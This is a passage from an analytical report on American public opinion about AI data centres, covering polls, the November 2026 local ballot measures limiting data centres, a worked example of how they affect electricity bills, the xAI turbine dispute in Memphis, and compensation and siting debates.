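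Some of the change came from people learning that data centres exist. The share who had heard a lot about them rose from 25 to 35 per cent, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 25 to 12. If each group had kept its January opinions, the larger number of informed people would have raised the environmental figure to about 47 per cent. Greater awareness therefore accounts for roughly half of the 15-point rise, and people who already knew about data centres changing their minds for the rest. For quality of life, awareness accounts for only about a third. (This assumes that the newly informed think like those who already were.)

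People used to be more willing to accept data centres elsewhere than in their own community. In a July poll for the climate coalition America Is All In (2026), adults supported building them in the United States by 43 to 34 per cent but opposed them locally by 44 to 35. The New York Times and Siena asked only about the country as a whole and found 61 per cent opposed. They polled likely voters rather than all adults, so the results are not directly comparable, but people no longer seem to object only to data centres near them.

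Competition with China persuades relatively few people to support data centres. When Gallup asked supporters of a local site for their reasons, 55 per cent mentioned jobs and 13 per cent tax revenue, and its written summary does not list China among the reasons. More people choose China when a pollster offers it as an answer. In a poll for the Deseret News and the Hinckley Institute, 26 per cent of all respondents said America needed data centres to compete with China, while nearly 60 per cent put protecting communities first (KSL's *New polling reveals Utahn's opinions on data centers in their neighborhoods*). In a June poll of registered voters, 29 per cent chose national security and China, while 54 per cent said data centres were not worth the strain on local resources (Power 107's *Poll*). Many people may also doubt that AI helps the country compete with China. In the Annenberg survey,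 those who expected it to hurt outnumbered those who expected it to help by 38 percentage points.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They favoured limits in 40 of them, according to the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down this count by type of measure.

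| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Approved |
| Requirement to hold a public vote on big projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centres | 2 | Approved |
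| Advisory vote in favour of data centres | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning of land for industry | 4 | Defeated |
| Data centres as a permitted use of a particular area | 1 | Defeated |
| Terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | Defeated |

The last row is the exception. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, turned down a review requirement that would have covered data centres.

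Other totals differ because people counted different things. Of Ballotpedia's 40 measures, 27 were restrictions or statements of opposition that passed, and 13 were measures favouring data centres that failed. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) lists at least 38 jurisdictions that voted for limits or bans, counting places rather than measures. Ballotpedia's measures came from at most 37 places, because four were in Wilmington, Ohio. The 38 jurisdictions must therefore include at least one whose vote Ballotpedia left out or classified differently.

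Opponents won 40 of 41 votes, but that may overstate how many American towns would refuse a data centre. Opponents are most likely to organise a vote where they expect to win, and a town that is content with its data centre has little reason to hold one. Nine of the 40 results were also only advisory. Still, voters had favoured limits in all six earlier local votes that year.

The partial bans often apply to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review (2026). That is enough power for about 10,000 GB200 chips, by the Carnegie paper's figures, so the limit allows an ordinary data centre but excludes anything suitable for training frontier models. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for a project that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and the project must also meet enforceable standards for its impact on the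 community.

More votes were due in December. Mandan, North Dakota, was to decide on a ban, and Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds for two data-centre projects.

Several states had already intervened. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on new facilities in New York, and Oregon paused some permits. Accounts differ on what Texas ordered in August. Pew describes a statewide moratorium on new data centres, Annenberg a pause in permits for large ones, and TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) a freeze on several pending projects until the state completes an audit. The difference matters a great deal to builders because Texas is among the three states with the most planned sites. An open-ended moratorium could lead them to build in other states, whereas a freeze that ends with an audit delays them by months.

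The issue may also have changed which candidates some people plan to vote for. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports that the share of people living within about a mile of a data centre who planned to vote Democratic rose from 54 to 61 per cent between May and October, while the national share rose from 53 to 55. Few people live that close, so the sample was probably small. Most voters in the New York Times and Siena poll cared more about the economy and foreign policy.

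### When a data centre raises other people's bills

Higher electricity bills were the greatest concern in the America Is All In poll, although opponents who answered Gallup in their own words talked more about water and energy use. A data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' bills, depending mainly on how much new equipment the utility has to buy.

Suppose a utility pays $1 billion a year for its power plants and lines, and its customers use 10 million megawatt-hours a year. The fixed cost is then $100 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year pays $1,000 towards the plants and lines, plus its share of the fuel. Then a data centre opens and uses 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, or about 285 megawatts around the clock.

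| Situation | Fixed costs ($ million a year) | Electricity sold (million MWh) | Household's share ($ a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| The utility has spare capacity | 1,000 | 12.5 | 800 |
| It adds equipment costing $400 million a year | 1,400 | 12.5 | 1,120 |
| The data centre then closes | 1,400 | 10 | 1,400 |

In this example, the household gains as long as the data centre adds less than $250 million a year to the utility's fixed costs. The household does worst if the data centre leaves before the equipment is paid off. That risk is realistic, since Meta's first lease at its Louisiana campus lasts only four years, while power plants and lines last for decades. A contract can protect the household by making the data centre pay for the equipment even if it stops using electricity.

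The example assumes that everyone pays the same rate and that the price of generating power doesn't change. If power plants are scarce, a large new customer can push up the wholesale price for everyone, even after paying for its own lines. The effect is smaller if the data centre agrees to switch off or use its own generators on the few days when demand peaks, because the utility then needs fewer new plants.

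Evidence from bills on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*. American electricity prices rose 6.7 per cent in a year, faster than inflation, but the causes included extreme weather and repairs to old equipment, so a household cannot tell how much of its increase is due to a nearby data centre. Long queues to connect new power plants suggest that spare capacity is running out in many places, which makes higher bills more likely than in the past.

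A builder can avoid the problem by generating its own power. President Trump has called for developers to do this and to compensate communities. But a site that stays off the grid pays nothing towards the grid's fixed costs, and if it burns gas, it may pollute its neighbours' air instead of raising their bills.

### Turbine exhaust in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's neighbours in Memphis had this experience when the company ran its turbines for months without a permit or pollution controls. People everywhere can use xAI's models, but only people nearby breathed the exhaust.

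Permits usually come with a public comment period, so residents lost their best chance to object before the turbines started, even if the county was right that the temporary turbines needed no permit. The July 2025 permit improved matters by requiring pollution controls that the county can enforce.

The arrangement for Colossus 2 is harder to defend. Because its data hall is in Tennessee and its power plant is in Mississippi, Memphis residents who live downwind can't vote for the officials who regulate the turbines. Any property tax that xAI pays on the warehouse goes to Tennessee, so it doesn't help families in Southaven. The NAACP's lawsuit is the main way left to challenge the plant. Even if the judge rules that the turbines were legal, the people living beside them will have had little say and no obvious share of the benefits.

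Some data centres are also built in places with money and political power. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more of them than any other American county and is also the richest, as the Washington Examiner's *The data center panic is winning while China cheers* (2026) points out. The burden on residents depends on the type of data centre nearby. One that draws its power from the grid can be noisy, but it does not burn gas on site all day.

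### What builders offer in return

Builders mostly offer communities jobs and tax revenue. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says communities already get "significant, tangible benefits" (Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Labour unions have been friendlier than the public because construction brings steady work and good wages. But that work ends when the site opens, and a data centre needs few permanent staff relative to its cost. The public is undecided about both benefits. In Pew's summer survey, 22 per cent thought data centres were mostly good for local jobs and 24 per cent mostly bad. On tax revenue, the split was 22 to 21, and 32 per cent were not sure.

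Tax incentives can cancel much of the gain. In the Carnegie model, state incentives are worth $338 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt site. The whole state gives up that money, but it equals about $14,000 for each resident of a county of 24,000 people. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports strong public support for repealing state tax breaks. Perry, Ohio, now requires financial guarantees, a milder remedy that lets a developer have the incentive if it puts up money to back its promises.

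A company could also pay residents directly. In June, researchers at the UVA National Security Institute asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds (*Data Center Opinion Project*, 2026). The median answer was $10,000, although 22 per cent said it would take more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is a lot for a 100-megawatt site, but the owner of a one-gigawatt site would recover it by opening about two weeks sooner.

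About 17 per cent of survey respondents already supported a data centre. If half of the others really accepted $10,000, almost 60 per cent would be in favour. But people may answer differently when the offer is real, and in a later UVA experiment direct payments raised support more than any other offer but still left it below average. A family that takes the $10,000 would also still need someone who can make the company fix its well if it runs dry.

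*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that promises to cover electricity costs and reduce environmental harm soften support for statewide moratoria. But when the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, asked voters about a voluntary industry pledge, 61 per cent wanted Congress to make it law and only 15 per cent thought the voluntary version was enough. In the UVA experiment, people also rated data-centre developers as more likely to break promises and hurt the community than builders of warehouses, nuclear plants or landfills.

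A pledge becomes enforceable when a company writes it into a permit, a contract with the town or its agreement with the utility, with a penalty for breaking it. The penalty has to cost the company more than it would gain by opening early. Residents also need figures for the site's water and power use, such as the electricity records Malaysia plans to demand, to check whether the company has kept its pledge. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, once enthusiastic about data centres, has proposed a law that would make operators pay the extra electricity and water costs they cause.

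### Whether a town may refuse a national project

Some supporters of data centres think a town should not be able to block something the country needs. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) argues that public opposition will significantly hinder America's effort to dominate AI. Trump wrote more bluntly that communities should refuse data centres only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor".

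The argument has some force, because towns that decide separately will tend to refuse too many projects whose benefits go mostly to people elsewhere, as they do with power lines and prisons. But it is an argument about all the refusals together, and it is weak against any single one. Even a three-month delay at every American site would leave most of the lead over China intact, so one town's vote would make no visible difference.

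If the country needs a site in a particular town, a state legislature or Congress can openly overrule the town and take responsibility for the decision. Because the country benefits, it should also pay, for example by protecting local households from higher bills and compensating those nearest the site. Leaving the town with the costs would confirm what many residents already suspect. Congress might not choose speed either. In CNBC's October poll, 52 per cent of registered voters wanted to pause advanced AI development until Congress adopts safety rules, and 32 per cent wanted to continue so as not to fall behind China.

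### What happens to the projects that towns refuse

Estimates of how much building the opposition has stopped vary widely. Cole gives $68 billion in blocked or stalled projects, but three weeks earlier colleagues at Cole's institute had given more than $100 billion. Mother Jones cites an estimate by the climate news site Heatmap that more than $260 billion in projects were cancelled in 2026, though some of those may have failed for lack of power, tenants or money. All of these figures probably overstate the loss of computing capacity, because developers often apply in several places for a project they intend to build once.

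The votes have not yet noticeably slowed the largest builders. Many states' laws protect projects that are already approved, and the four hyperscalers kept their spending plans high throughout the year. Sites take about two years to build, so the refusals of November 2026 would mostly affect sites opening in 2028 or later.

Many blocked projects will probably move elsewhere. More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centres, according to Heatmap figures cited by TechRadar, but the United States has more than 3,000 counties and many more towns. Most of the sites now in development are in rural areas. Developers' choices are limited, however, because few places have enough spare power and starting again causes expensive delays. Refusals will slow the whole build-out only when developers run out of good alternative sites with enough power. Statewide pauses could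 bring that about much faster than town votes.

Refusals may benefit companies that already have approved or working sites. National Law Review cites early market commentary that such sites are becoming more valuable because they face less new competition and their owners may be able to charge more. If new restrictions raised rents by 5 per cent, a 100-megawatt site in the Carnegie model would gain about $850 million in value. Cloud customers would pay for this gain, most of which would go to the companies that built first. Voters who ban a new data centre can spare their town its noise and exhaust, but they may also increase the profits of the companies whose expansion they oppose.
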